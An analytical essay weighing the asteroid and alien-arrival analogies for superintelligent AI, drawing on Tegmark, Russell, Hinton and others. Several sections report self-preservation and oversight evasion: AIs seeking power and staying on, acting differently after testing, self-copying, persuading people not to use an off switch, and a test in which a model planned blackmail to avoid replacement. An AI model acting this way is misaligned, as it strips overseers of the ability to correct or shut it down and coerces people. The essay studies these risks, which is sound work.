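# Comparing superintelligent AI to an asteroid strike or an alien arrival

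## The two comparisons and where they come from

Two comparisons recur in warnings about superintelligent AI. The asteroid comparison likens it to a large object on course to hit Earth, usually with reference to *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which astronomers find such an object and fail to get anyone to deal with it. The alien arrival comparison likens it to a more advanced civilisation that has sent word it will reach Earth within a few decades. Scientists who have used one or both include Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. Taken literally, both comparisons describe a threat from outside humanity, whereas people are building AI themselves.

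### Superintelligence, misalignment and agency

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, distinguished it from artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which could learn and do most of the intellectual work that people do, including AI development. Many researchers expect superintelligence to follow AGI because AGI could itself develop AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that outdid people at all such work could design a machine better than itself. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reported that Hinton thinks AI is close to an intermediate stage at which systems develop their own successors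 without human help.

An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from what its makers or humanity want, even if it has no malice. Russell's lecture slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, list "spontaneous malevolence" as a misconception and say that we need to assume only competent decision making. His example is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got his wish, and could no longer eat. The problem is what the request leaves out. A system that pursues a goal as hard as it can will often push anything the goal omits to an extreme, because doing so helps a little and has no downside for the system. A machine of this kind told only to make paper clips has no reason to spare anything it could turn into paper clips.

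Agency is the capacity to pursue aims and to adapt one's actions to what others do. A chess player shows agency when her opponent blocks one attack and she looks for another. An asteroid has no agency because gravity and momentum determine its path, and it will not steer back if a spacecraft nudges it off course. In a public interview recorded in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton explained how an AI system could develop a worrying kind of agency. Developers who want an AI agent to carry out a task must let it form subgoals, much as a traveller from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. Having more power helps with most tasks, and an agent can't finish any task while it is switched off, so Hinton expects agents to work out for themselves that gaining power and staying switched on are useful subgoals.

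Only the alien comparison can represent an AI that notices people's countermeasures and responds to them, because aliens, unlike an asteroid, have agency.

### How an analogy carries a conclusion

Every analogy has a source, the familiar thing that people reason from, and a target, the thing they want to understand. Someone who argues by analogy matches features of the source with features of the target, then takes a conclusion that is true of the source and carries it over. Set out in four lines, the asteroid argument goes like this:

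1. A large asteroid on course for Earth could kill everyone.
2. Superintelligence could kill everyone.
3. If astronomers found such an asteroid, governments ought to start work on deflecting it at once.
4. So governments ought to start work at once on steering AI away from that outcome.

The alien argument has the same build:

1. An advanced civilisation on its way to Earth would be more capable than humanity and have aims of its own.
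2. Superintelligence would be more capable than humanity and could have aims of its own.
3. If people knew that such visitors were coming, they ought to use the remaining decades to prepare.
4. So people ought to use the time before superintelligence to prepare.

In both comparisons, the first two lines draw the parallel, the third states the lesson of the source and the fourth applies it to AI. A critic can deny the parallel, for instance by arguing that superintelligence would pose no such danger, or accept it and point to a difference that affects whether the lesson carries over. Most differences don't affect this. Asteroids are made of rock and AI runs on computer chips, but the reasons for deflecting an asteroid are that it could kill everyone and that deflection might work. The fourth line would therefore be much weaker if there were no workable way to steer AI, or if astronomers could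 calculate the asteroid's course while AI researchers could only guess at AI's.

Analogies can also imply more than their users intend. Matthijs Maas collected examples in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, a 2023 survey from the Institute for Law & AI. People who call data "oil" treat it as a commodity that belongs to whoever extracts it, and overlook whether the extractor had any right to it. People who liken data to sunlight treat it as a common resource, and pay less attention to the privacy of the individuals it describes. Likening AI to an asteroid can similarly suggest that nobody is responsible for building it and nobody can decide not to, because nobody launches an asteroid.

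Maas cites a 2011 experiment on how far the choice of metaphor sways people. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order policies, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those public health officials use. Most of the "virus" group still favoured law and order, but by a smaller majority.

Maas also holds that in some sense a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a given purpose. That seems right for a loose label such as "electronic brain", but it is too lenient for the two arguments above, because their conclusions about what people ought to do can be mistaken.

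### The film

Adam McKay's film *Don't Look Up* is about a comet, though Tegmark and others usually call it an asteroid. An astronomy student discovers the comet, and her adviser calculates that it will hit Earth in about six months and is large enough to cause a mass extinction. The White House shows little interest, and the hosts of a morning television show treat the news as light entertainment. The president acts only when a scandal threatens her. To distract from it, she announces a mission to knock the comet off course with nuclear weapons.

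The plan is workable and the rockets lift off. Then a technology billionaire, one of the president's main donors, learns that the comet contains rare-earth elements worth trillions of dollars. The president calls off the mission in favour of his scheme to break the comet up and recover the pieces from the ocean, using technology that no outside scientist has reviewed. Some people are terrified, some look forward to the mining jobs and some deny that there is a comet at all. By the time the comet is visible in the sky, the scientists are urging people to look up and the president is running a campaign telling them not to. The billionaire's scheme fails and the comet hits Earth.

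McKay and his co-writer David Sirota meant *Don't Look Up* as a satire of the response to climate change. The premise came from an offhand remark Sirota made while the two were complaining about how little coverage climate change got. He said it was as if a comet were on its way to destroy everyone and no one cared. Tegmark knows this history and considers the film an even better parody of the reaction to AI. When TIME asked him which work of science fiction best represents the likely future of AI, he named *Don't Look Up*, "if the asteroid represents superintelligence".

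The comet had therefore already stood for one human-made danger before Tegmark used it for another. It is a poor picture of where either danger comes from, because people don't make comets. The people in the film fit better: the officials who look away, the donor who sees a fortune in a comet that could wipe out humanity, and the public that argues over whether it exists. A comparison to *Don't Look Up* involves both an object in space and a society that mishandles it, and the society can be an apt comparison even when the object is not.

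### From Russell's lecture to Hinton's interviews

Among these writers, the alien comparison came first. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, traces it to a talk he gave in November 2013 at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He asked an audience of mostly retired people to imagine that an alien civilisation had given notice of its arrival. In a later talk he made the notice an email, to which humanity sends an out-of-office reply. In April 2014 Russell and the physicists Tegmark, Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek brought the idea to a wider public in an article about the film *Transcendence*, which The Independent also ran under the title *Stephen Hawking*. Tegmark's essay of 25 April 2023, published five months after the release of ChatGPT, added the asteroid comparison and referred to the film *Don't Look Up*.

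Hinton has since become the most prominent user of the alien image. "Are we creating alien beings?" was the title of his July 2025 interview and of a lecture at MIT on 26 May 2026 (MIT IMES, *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2026). In October 2026 he turned the question into a statement, telling the *Guardian*, "Now we're creating alien beings," and giving humanity "a couple of years to adapt" (Constantin, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, 2026). He was still using the phrase in November, when Kennedy interviewed him for Channel 4 News.

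The asteroid and the aliens appeared together at the start, in Russell's talk at Dulwich. He offered his audience five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity. They included an asteroid impact, as one of the ways everyone might die, a visit from a superior alien civilisation, and superintelligent AI. Russell chose AI over the others.

### An alien mind and an alien arrival

In a survey, Maas gathered 55 analogies for AI and sorted them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what unintended effects it has. The group about what AI is includes "alien", along with "brain", "black box" and "supernatural entity". Maas's example of the alien analogy is the shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories that AI researchers adopted as a half-joking emblem for language models. In his account, the "alien"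 label draws policymakers' attention to inhumanity, incomprehensibility and deception.

The survey has no entry for an asteroid or an approaching alien civilisation. The nearest is "driver of global catastrophic or existential risk", which states the danger without comparing it to anything. Maas describes his list as non-exhaustive, so the omission is weak evidence that few people were using either comparison. A more likely explanation is that both comparisons describe humanity's situation, with a danger ahead, some time left and too little being done, while most of Maas's entries describe the technology or its uses.

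The word "alien" covers two separate claims. One is that AI is an alien kind of mind, which works in ways unlike a human mind, so people who guess at its motives from their own will guess badly. The other is that AI is arriving like aliens, meaning that something more capable than humanity will be here before long and people should be getting ready. Either claim can be true without the other. An octopus has about as strange a mind as any animal on Earth, but people don't need to prepare for it. Visitors from another star would be worth preparing for even if they thought exactly as people do.

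These writers do not always keep the two senses of "alien" apart. The 2014 article and Russell's email are only about the arrival of superior aliens and do not describe how they think. Tegmark's essay, which also uses the asteroid comparison, applies "alien" in the other sense, to digital minds that lack human compassion and do not care about people. Hinton's phrase "alien beings" describes the kind of thing AI is, and his verb "creating" makes clear that humans are making it. But he also speaks of having a couple of years to adapt, a deadline that fits the arrival sense. Keen On's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'* uses an image of arrival too, summarising his argument as a warning that people should be as concerned as if they had spotted an alien invasion fleet through a telescope.

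Different evidence bears on each claim. Researchers can test how alien an AI's mind is by studying existing systems, and their findings hold whether superintelligence is two years away or fifty. The claim about arrival depends on forecasts of what developers will build and when. Only this second claim, which pictures an alien fleet already on its way, presents AI as a threat from outside, since a thoroughly alien mind could still be one that people built.

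## The case for the asteroid comparison

Tegmark opens his April 2023 essay by asking readers to imagine that astronomers have found a large asteroid heading for Earth, and that half of all astronomers give it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He says we might expect humanity to rush to deflect it. He then cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least the same chance of causing extinction, though the researchers were giving opinions, while astronomers would calculate their figure. In his view, the most influential responses to AI have been denial, mockery and resignation.

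His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. There is a credible chance that superintelligence will cause human extinction.
2. Many of the people who know most about AI are warning of it.
3. Governments and companies can do something now that would lower the chance.
4. When a danger could kill everyone and people are able to make it less likely, they have a duty to act on a credible warning without waiting for certainty.
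5. So governments and companies ought to act now.

The asteroid comparison supports only premise 4. Premises 1 to 3 are claims about AI, and no fact about asteroids can establish them. Most people already accept premise 4 for asteroids, since hardly anyone would want to wait until astronomers were certain of an impact before acting. Anyone who rejects it for AI has to name a relevant difference between the two cases. Arithmetic also supports the premise, because a 10% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 million, which would justify very expensive precautions.

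Premise 2 has gained support since 2023. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported that a departing safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years above 10%. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, would discount such testimony because most predictions by people in AI have been wrong and working in the industry makes them less reliable. These are fair reasons to distrust a company's promises about its products, but weaker reasons to dismiss someone who is leaving the company and has no product to sell.

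Premise 3 is the hardest to defend. The scientists in *Don't Look Up* have a workable plan from early on, but Tegmark admits that AI researchers have no trustworthy plan for aligning or controlling a superintelligence. He asks for time to find one, starting with a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Business Today (2023) missed this admission and reported that scientists had "a workable plan" for AI too. The comparison makes this mistake easy, because the scientists in the film do have such a plan.

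At present, people can mostly just delay superintelligence or refuse to build it. In September 2023 Tegmark told TIME that potentially dangerous AI products should need expert approval before launch, as new drugs do. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, has since called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the signatories include Hinton, Russell and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks a slowdown might need the agreement of fewer than ten people, but he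 also told Tom Reed that none of the heads of the AI companies want to hear this. Premise 3 is therefore plausible if it means that people could slow AI down, but not yet if it means that they know how to make superintelligence safe.

### Thirteen ways of not looking up

Most of the essay is a list of thirteen responses to AI, which Tegmark phrases as remarks about an asteroid and then answers. Only his answer about distraction depends on the comparison. The comparison somewhat strengthens his answers about the value of AI and about rivalry with China, and the other ten would work just as well without it.

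"There is no asteroid" stands for the view that human-level AI is impossible because such intelligence can exist only in brains. Tegmark answers that intelligence is information processing, and that it doesn't matter whether carbon or silicon does it. He invites anyone who disagrees to name tasks that AI will never be able to do. "It won't hit us for a long ..." stands for the view that AGI is decades away. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Tegmark replies that Hinton had recently cut his estimate of the time to AGI from between 20 and 50 years to 20 or less, and that a prediction market forecast less than a year between AGI and superintelligence.

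He uses "The asteroid will stop before hitting us" to describe the assumption that progress will stall at about the level of AGI. He answers with I. J. Good's argument that a machine able to design machines could improve on itself. He adds that once humans are no longer involved, each doubling of capability might take weeks or hours instead of years. He uses "The asteroid will almost stop" for a narrower claim, also made by experts, that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, are unlikely to improve themselves quickly. He points out that Good never assumed the design would stay the same. Humans multiplied their ability to process information by inventing printing, universities and computers, without growing bigger brains. He argues that better designs than GPT-4 must exist, since Einstein's brain outperformed it at physics using 12 watts and far less data.

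These are serious arguments, but the asteroid labels are unfair to the other side. Asteroids don't stop in mid-flight, so the labels make the view that AI will stall sound silly before anyone has examined it. Technologies do stall. Airliners today, for example, fly no faster than those of the 1960s. Whether AI will stall is a question about AI research, and Tegmark's answer depends on whether Good was right.

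The claim "We'll be fine even if the asteroid hits us" covers several assurances: that AI can't be conscious, that it can't have goals, that more intelligent beings are kinder, and that AI will remain a tool. Tegmark answers with other comparisons. People drove the West African black rhino extinct without hating rhinos, because people were smarter and had other uses for its habitat and horns. Someone chased by a heat-seeking missile would not be comforted to hear that it wasn't conscious, and an orangutan whose forest people are clearing would be unwise to count on their kindness. Tegmark needs these examples because the asteroid comparison assumes that a superintelligence would do harm, as everyone knows a large asteroid would, when that is the very point in dispute.

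The distraction objection is that people should focus on bias, surveillance, job losses and the other harms AI can do before superintelligence exists. Tegmark wants more work on all of them, but he says that keeping quiet about extinction would be like keeping quiet about an incoming asteroid because it distracts from climate change. That is a good reply to someone who thinks the danger is real but a lower priority. It doesn't answer Ball, who thinks the apocalyptic fears are fantasies, because people with good reason to think there is no asteroid don't have to discuss one.

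"Don't talk about the asteroid" refers to silence about superintelligence, which Tegmark attributes to AI companies' fear of regulation and researchers' fear of losing their funding. As an example, he cites a statement in which current and former presidents of the largest AI society endorsed work on a long list of risks but left out superintelligence. He argues that deflecting the asteroid has to begin with a broad conversation. His complaint has become dated since 2023. Hinton now gives his warnings to national newspapers and broadcasters, and a US senator has put the word "superintelligence" in the title of a bill.

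Tegmark answers the response "We've already taken all necessary precautions" with four old rules for powerful AI: don't teach it to code, don't connect it to the internet, don't give outsiders a public interface for building on it, and don't start an arms race. The industry has broken all four. The asteroid comparison can't support this answer, because the rules are about how people develop and release AI, and people don't make asteroids.

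The next response, "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable," comes directly from the film, in which a billionaire wants the comet's minerals. Some people similarly oppose efforts to prevent superintelligence because of the wealth and knowledge it could bring. Tegmark agrees that the benefits could be enormous if the superintelligence is aligned. The film makes it easy to see the mistake of counting a reward without asking whether anyone will be alive to collect it, but it also makes the opposing case look worse than it is. The comet offers money, mainly to a man who is already rich. An aligned superintelligence might end diseases that kill millions of people, and a parent with a sick child has a stronger reason to take a risk than a mining company does.

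"Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first" is a joke about the argument that if America slows down, China will get there first. Tegmark doubts that six months would decide the matter. He says the two countries are probably in a "suicide race", and that losing control to digital minds that don't care about people would be worse than losing it to Chinese minds. The joke works because no country gains by being the first to suffer an impact. The same is true of AI only if the country that builds a superintelligence can't control it. Someone who expects the United States to control its own would see getting there first as an ordinary advantage.

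Tegmark answers the remaining three briefly. To people who say that humanity deserves the impact, he replies that a low opinion of humanity gives nobody the right to condemn everyone else. "Asteroids are the natural next stage of cosmic life" represents the view that AI would be a worthy successor to humanity. He replies that the range of possible minds is vast, and that one people stumbled into creating would probably lack consciousness, compassion and morality. To those who call superintelligence inevitable, he replies that not trying guarantees failure, and he switches from the asteroid comparison to a cliff that humanity is racing towards.

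### What the asteroid gets across

The comparison makes some features of the danger easy to grasp. An asteroid has an arrival date, so there is limited time to act. An impact large enough to cause extinction would kill people in every country, including those who had ignored the warnings and those who had hoped to profit. Many people associate dangerous AI with robots that turn evil, and an asteroid is a quick way to explain that something can be deadly without malice.

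The deadline is the weakest part of the comparison, because nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive. In *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that they would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. A range that wide can justify starting work at once, but a government cannot use it to work out how long it can safely pause.

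Governments already take precautions against asteroids, which also gives the comparison a real precedent. Astronomers photograph the sky repeatedly, look for points of light that move against the stars, and calculate their orbits. NASA has counted 874 near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across and estimates that about 50 remain to be found, which would mean roughly 95% are known. Astronomers have found fewer than half of those above 140 metres, which are big enough to destroy a city. To find more, NASA is building NEO Surveyor, its first space telescope for planetary defence.

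Early discovery matters because a small push has longer to take effect. As a rough rule that ignores the details of real orbits, the change in speed an asteroid needs is the distance it has to move divided by the time left. Moving an asteroid by the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, takes a change of about 2 centimetres per second with ten years left, 20 with one year, and 40 with the six months that the characters have in *Don't Look Up*. Lori Glaze, then director of planetary science at NASA, said in CBS News' *NASA confirms DART probe's crash into an asteroid successfully changed its course* that the farther away people detect and reach a threatening object, the less force they need to deflect it.

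She was speaking about the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, or DART, the first attempt to move an asteroid on purpose. On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a body 170 metres wide that circles a larger asteroid called Didymos. Neither was a threat to Earth. They suited a test because astronomers could time Dimorphos's orbit before and after the crash. NASA had set 73 seconds as the smallest change that would count as a success, and it measured a change of 32 minutes, give or take two, from 11 hours 55 minutes to 11 hours 23 minutes. Researchers later refined the figure to 33 minutes.

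The debris that flew off Dimorphos roughly doubled the push from the spacecraft alone. It also slightly altered the path of both asteroids around the Sun, as NASA reported in March 2026. To detect this, volunteers around the world recorded 22 occasions when the asteroid briefly blocked a star's light. The pair's 770-day orbit changed by 0.15 seconds, and their speed by about 4 centimetres an hour. Another spacecraft has gone to inspect the damage. ESA's *Hera's asteroid shows its crater face*, from December 2026, has a picture of Dimorphos in which one entire side is a flattened crater.

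NASA did all this without knowing of any large asteroid on course for Earth, which makes planetary defence a good example of acting before a danger is certain. The work is unfinished, though. In February 2026 NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said that astronomers had located only about 40% of the asteroids above 140 metres, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that humanity currently had no way to deflect the rest. DART showed that the method works, but no spacecraft is ready to use it. Governments have been this slow even though no company makes money from leaving asteroids alone. A pause in AI development would require some of the world's richest companies to give up revenue, so governments may well be slower to arrange one.

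### A rock does not push back

The main weakness of the comparison is that an asteroid has no agency. It can't hide from a telescope, learn from a failed attempt to deflect it, or persuade anyone to call off the mission. This lack of agency is also why DART was worth doing. A similar asteroid on course for Earth would respond to a similar push in much the same way, because it can't tell a real deflection from a test.

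Tegmark, like Hinton, expects a superintelligence to try to preserve itself and gather resources. Bensinger and colleagues think it very likely that a superintelligence will pursue the wrong goals. Such an AI could behave well during testing and differently afterwards. It could copy itself to other computers, or make itself so useful that nobody wanted to switch it off. Safety tests on weaker systems might then reveal little about a stronger one, whereas engineers can learn a good deal about a dangerous asteroid from a test on a harmless one.

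Agency also changes the deadline for intervening. The longer people wait to deflect an asteroid, the harder they have to push it, but it never starts to resist. People could lose the ability to intervene with AI as soon as a system was capable enough to stop them, which might be well before it did any visible harm. The comparison is too mild on this point, because anyone who plans for superintelligence as they would for an asteroid is likely to think they have more time than they do.

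A defender can reply that the comparison was meant to describe how people respond to a warning, not AI itself, and that an asteroid serves that purpose as well as anything else. Tegmark's essay gives this reply some support, since all thirteen items on his list are things people say.

The reply works against complacency, because officials who ignore a credible warning for being inconvenient are at fault whether the danger is a comet or a computer program. It works less well for the choice of remedy, because a sensible response depends on the nature of the threat. The president in the film is wrong to cancel the nuclear mission because it could have succeeded. To accuse a real government of the same mistake, a critic would have to name a measure that could succeed against something able to resist it. Tegmark also went beyond human behaviour. He opened with the odds of an impact and told TIME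 that the film shows where humanity is heading as well as where it stands.

### The asteroid since 2023

The economist Edoardo Campanella (2024) wrote that the emergence of an intelligence able to marginalise humanity was, "like a future asteroid strike", as plausible as human evolution itself. His comparison presents superintelligence as something to take seriously over the long run, but it does not suggest, as Tegmark's does, that the asteroid is already on its way.

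Tegmark chose the asteroid because people might deflect it, and he used the image to argue for a pause in AI development. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) uses the same image to mock one. It likens a June 2026 proposal for enforcing and monitoring an optional pause to a wail from a committee room as the Chicxulub asteroid, which killed off the dinosaurs, hurtles towards Mexico. In this version, the asteroid is moments from impact and the committee looks ridiculous for meeting at all.

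Explicit asteroid comparisons seem to have been rare among campaigners and politicians in 2025 and 2026. Some warn of an approaching threat without mentioning an asteroid. CryptoSlate's headline *‘People deserve to know this threat is coming’* could describe an asteroid, but in the article Max Winga of the campaign group ControlAI complains that AI companies have "blindsided the world" with the speed of their work, and he wants someone to step in and slow them down. The announcement of the Sanders and Casar bill is blunter about who is responsible, promising in its first sentence to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control.

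## The case for the alien arrival comparison

The alien arrival comparison keeps the asteroid's deadline and adds a party with its own aims. People have used it to make several points, though, and in their versions the aliens are decades away, already here or still being built.

### From a message to an invasion fleet

In their 2014 article in The Independent, Russell and his co-authors used the alien comparison to argue that the problem of AI was being neglected. They called AI potentially the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and said experts were not doing all they could to get the better outcome. They imagined a superior civilisation sending word that it would arrive in a few decades, with nothing in the message to suggest hostility. People would probably not reply, they wrote, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on". Yet little serious research on AI's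 risks and benefits was going on outside a few non-profit institutes.

In Russell's email version, aliens write to humanity at a United Nations address to warn that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and they get an out-of-office reply. That reply means nobody has read the warning, whereas the people who promise to leave the lights on have at least read theirs. The address is also part of the joke, because the United Nations comes closest to representing all of humanity but can't commit any AI company to anything.

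Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and podcaster, used the comparison in a 2016 TED talk and credited Russell. In his version, the aliens give fifty years' notice and tell people to get ready. Harris was answering the assurance that superintelligence is 50 or 100 years off. He argued that a distant date isn't reassuring when nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. If preparing for the aliens takes ten years, people can wait forty years before starting, but if it takes sixty, they are already late.

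In Hinton's 2023 version, the aliens arrive without notice. In The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023), an interview from the week his departure from Google became public, he said it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't quite realised "because they speak very good English". He had been shocked that one of Google's language models could explain why a joke was funny. The aliens' English disguises them because people take a fluent speaker for something familiar.

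By 2025 Hinton was describing the aliens as still in space, in an invasion fleet seen through a telescope. The earliest traceable use of this image is his interview with the podcaster Andrew Keen, which Keen On America had online by late August 2025. The notes to that episode give no arrival date. A version in which the fleet is ten years away probably comes from an interview on Bloomberg TV's *Wall Street Week*. That version circulated together with a remark, credited by NDTV to the Bloomberg interview, that Elon Musk would get richer while many people lost their jobs. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments* (Ma, 2025) dates the interview to Friday 31 October. In the ten-year version, Hinton adds that people are building these aliens themselves.

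In October 2026, Hinton made the comparison without the spaceships, saying "Now we're creating alien beings". He was answering Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had said that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong. Constantin reports that Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. That reply is hard to reconcile with telling people they have a couple of years to adapt, which is a forecast.

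In the abstract of his MIT talk *Living with Alien Beings*, Hinton proposes to speculate on why the public is not more scared of AI taking over. He singles out the "crazy idea" that language models are just "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that string words together by probability without understanding them. People who picture a parrot are unlikely to worry about being outwitted, and Hinton offers the image of an alien in its place.

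### The argument in premises

Most of these versions share one argument:

1. Something more capable than humanity is on its way.
2. Nobody knows what it will want.
3. Its greater capability will give it power over humanity.
4. Humanity has notice, and so has time to prepare.
5. When the outcome could be disastrous and preparing could help, it is irrational to ignore such notice.
6. So humanity ought to start preparing now.

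The alien comparison is most useful for premise 5, because hardly anyone would defend answering the aliens' message with an out-of-office reply. Premises 1 and 4 still depend on forecasts about AI. Hinton's 2023 version doesn't fit the argument, because its aliens have already landed, which leaves no time to prepare.

The alien comparison makes premise 3 look easier to defend than it is. Aliens who crossed the space between stars would have shown their power by arriving, while an AI could be brilliant and still have no ships, weapons or hands. Hinton answers that an AI could get what it needed by talking. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he says that Donald Trump invaded the Capitol without going there, just by talking to people, and that AIs are already about as persuasive as a person.

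Hinton also challenged his interviewer from The Spectator to name a less intelligent thing that controls a more intelligent one. Covid didn't count, he said, because a virus does damage without being in charge. The only case he knew of was a baby controlling its mother. He said the baby can do this because its mother cares about it and can't stand its crying, and because the two are closer in intelligence than people and a superintelligence would be.

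Governments employ physicists whose work no minister understands, and the physicists don't take over. But that arrangement lasts because physicists need salaries and the state has police. Premise 3 therefore depends on whether a superintelligence would need anything that people could withhold. At first it would need electricity and computer chips, which people supply. It is much less clear how long this need would restrain it, especially if it could persuade its suppliers to cooperate.

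### An opponent that studies the defence

Aliens, unlike an asteroid, could respond to people's defenses by trying something new. Suppose a safeguard stops 99 attempts out of 100. Against a single asteroid, that leaves a 1% chance of disaster. Against an opponent who can make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and with 300 attempts it is about 95%. An opponent who learned from each failure would need fewer attempts. People might not be able to learn from a failed safeguard. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," Hinton said in the October interview that Constantin describes.

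Hinton's example of a fixed defence is the off switch. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has suggested a big button that would shut AI down. Hinton told One Decision that a more intelligent AI could persuade the people in charge of the button that pressing it would be disastrous. It might also interfere with the mechanism behind the button, since by then it would be allocating jobs to data centres. Even if engineers made the switch perfectly reliable, the AI could still persuade people not to use it.

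Hinton also cites a test in which an AI model learned from an engineer's emails that he was having an affair, then learned that he was about to replace it. The model planned to blackmail him. Researchers dispute whether present models have aims in any full sense. Even so, the test shows how a safeguard can fail without a mechanical fault, because the engineer could still switch the model off but the blackmail was meant to make him afraid to do so.

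Agency also has an advantage that these warnings seldom include. Visitors with aims, unlike a comet, could be open to bargaining. They might accept a trade, or keep a promise because it suited them, and they might even like people. Preparing for them could include learning to communicate and working out what each side could offer the other. But visitors who planned to break an agreement would have every reason to seem friendly until they no longer needed the agreement.

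### Why unknown aims are a reason to prepare

Preparing for the newcomers would make sense even without evidence of hostility, unless it cost more than it was likely to save. Let *p* be the chance that their aims would lead to human extinction, and *r* the share of that danger that preparation would remove. The expected number of lives saved is then *p* × *r* × 8 billion, which is 8 million if *p* is 1% and *r* is 10%.

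In the notes published by Keen On, Hinton treats his estimate of 10 to 20% as an admission that nobody knows the chance, except that it is more than 1% and less than 99%. With *r* still at 10%, the expected number of lives saved is between 8 million and 792 million. Preparing is worth a great deal even at the low end, so it can start before anyone knows what the newcomers want.

The weak point is *r*, which would be zero if the newcomers were so far ahead that nothing people did could affect the outcome. Preparation would then be pointless whatever *p* was. This is a serious problem for the literal alien story, since a civilisation able to reach Earth might be beyond human influence. It is less serious for AI, because people decide how to train it and where to run it before it becomes more capable than they are.

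In 2023 Hinton told The Spectator, in what he called a very sloppy summary of Pascal, that someone with two alternatives and very little understanding should say 50%. Ignorance can't justify that number, because the answer depends on how one counts the alternatives. If one divides "AI does not kill humanity" into "AI helps humanity" and "AI never becomes that capable", the chance of extinction drops from a half to a third with no new evidence.

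He has better reasons for worrying about unknown aims. One is that power is a useful subgoal for most tasks. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his view that such subgoals could make an AI want to get rid of people even if no bad actor was involved, because it mainly cares about the goal someone has given it. A person who knew nothing about an AI's final aim could still reasonably guess some of its intermediate ones.

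Hinton also argues that if several AIs exist and one starts copying itself, the one that is best at copying itself will replace the others, as a more infectious strain of a virus replaces a less infectious one. Being nice to people might not help an AI make copies, so he sees no reason to expect the surviving AIs to be nice. This is plausible for AIs that copy themselves. At present, though, companies do most of the copying, and they have reason to copy models that customers find helpful. Selection by people turned wolves into dogs, but it could also favour an AI that only seems helpful.

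People would not know what real aliens wanted because they had never met them, but they would not know what an AI wanted because of how companies make it. Hinton told One Decision that programmers write the code that tells a neural network how to learn, and the network then learns what it knows from data. Their control is therefore more like a parent's over a child than a programmer's over ordinary software, where changing a few lines changes the behaviour. He added that chatbots learn from everything their makers can find on the web, including the diaries of serial killers. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts systems that people grow with systems they craft, and discusses the problem of "alien drives" that emerge in training. On this view, a company could build a superintelligence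 without knowing what it wanted.

### Rosenberg's arrival-mind paradox

Aliens made here may be as hard to read as aliens from space, and Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, thinks that being made here makes matters worse. In a November 2023 essay for Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, he paraphrases his 2020 book *Arrival Mind*. He writes that an alien species is heading for Earth and that many people say it will be here within 20 years. He then reveals that it is coming from a well-funded research lab whose staff have good intentions.

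Rosenberg argues that people would fear a mysterious ship speeding towards Earth more than an AI made on Earth, although they should fear the AI far more. He calls this the arrival-mind paradox. Aliens would have to learn about humanity from scratch, but an AI would know people's motives and weaknesses from the moment it arrived, because people would have spent decades teaching it how they think, feel and act. Companies are already training systems to sense emotions, predict reactions and influence opinions. Rosenberg rejects the hope that human data will produce a humanlike mind, saying that developers are training AI "to know humans, not to be human".

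That reply is sound. A con artist may understand a victim better than the victim's family does, and that makes the fraud worse. Rosenberg also expects superintelligent AI to be sentient and have a will of its own by 2040, but the paradox doesn't require this, because a system without feelings could use the same knowledge of people to get its way.

His conclusion that an AI made here is more dangerous than aliens from afar doesn't follow, however, because it holds only if the two are otherwise alike. Aliens who had crossed interstellar space would have far greater physical power than a new AI in a data centre. They might also have learned about humans from decades of radio and television broadcasts. Nobody could examine them before they landed, whereas developers can test an AI, change its training or decline to build it.

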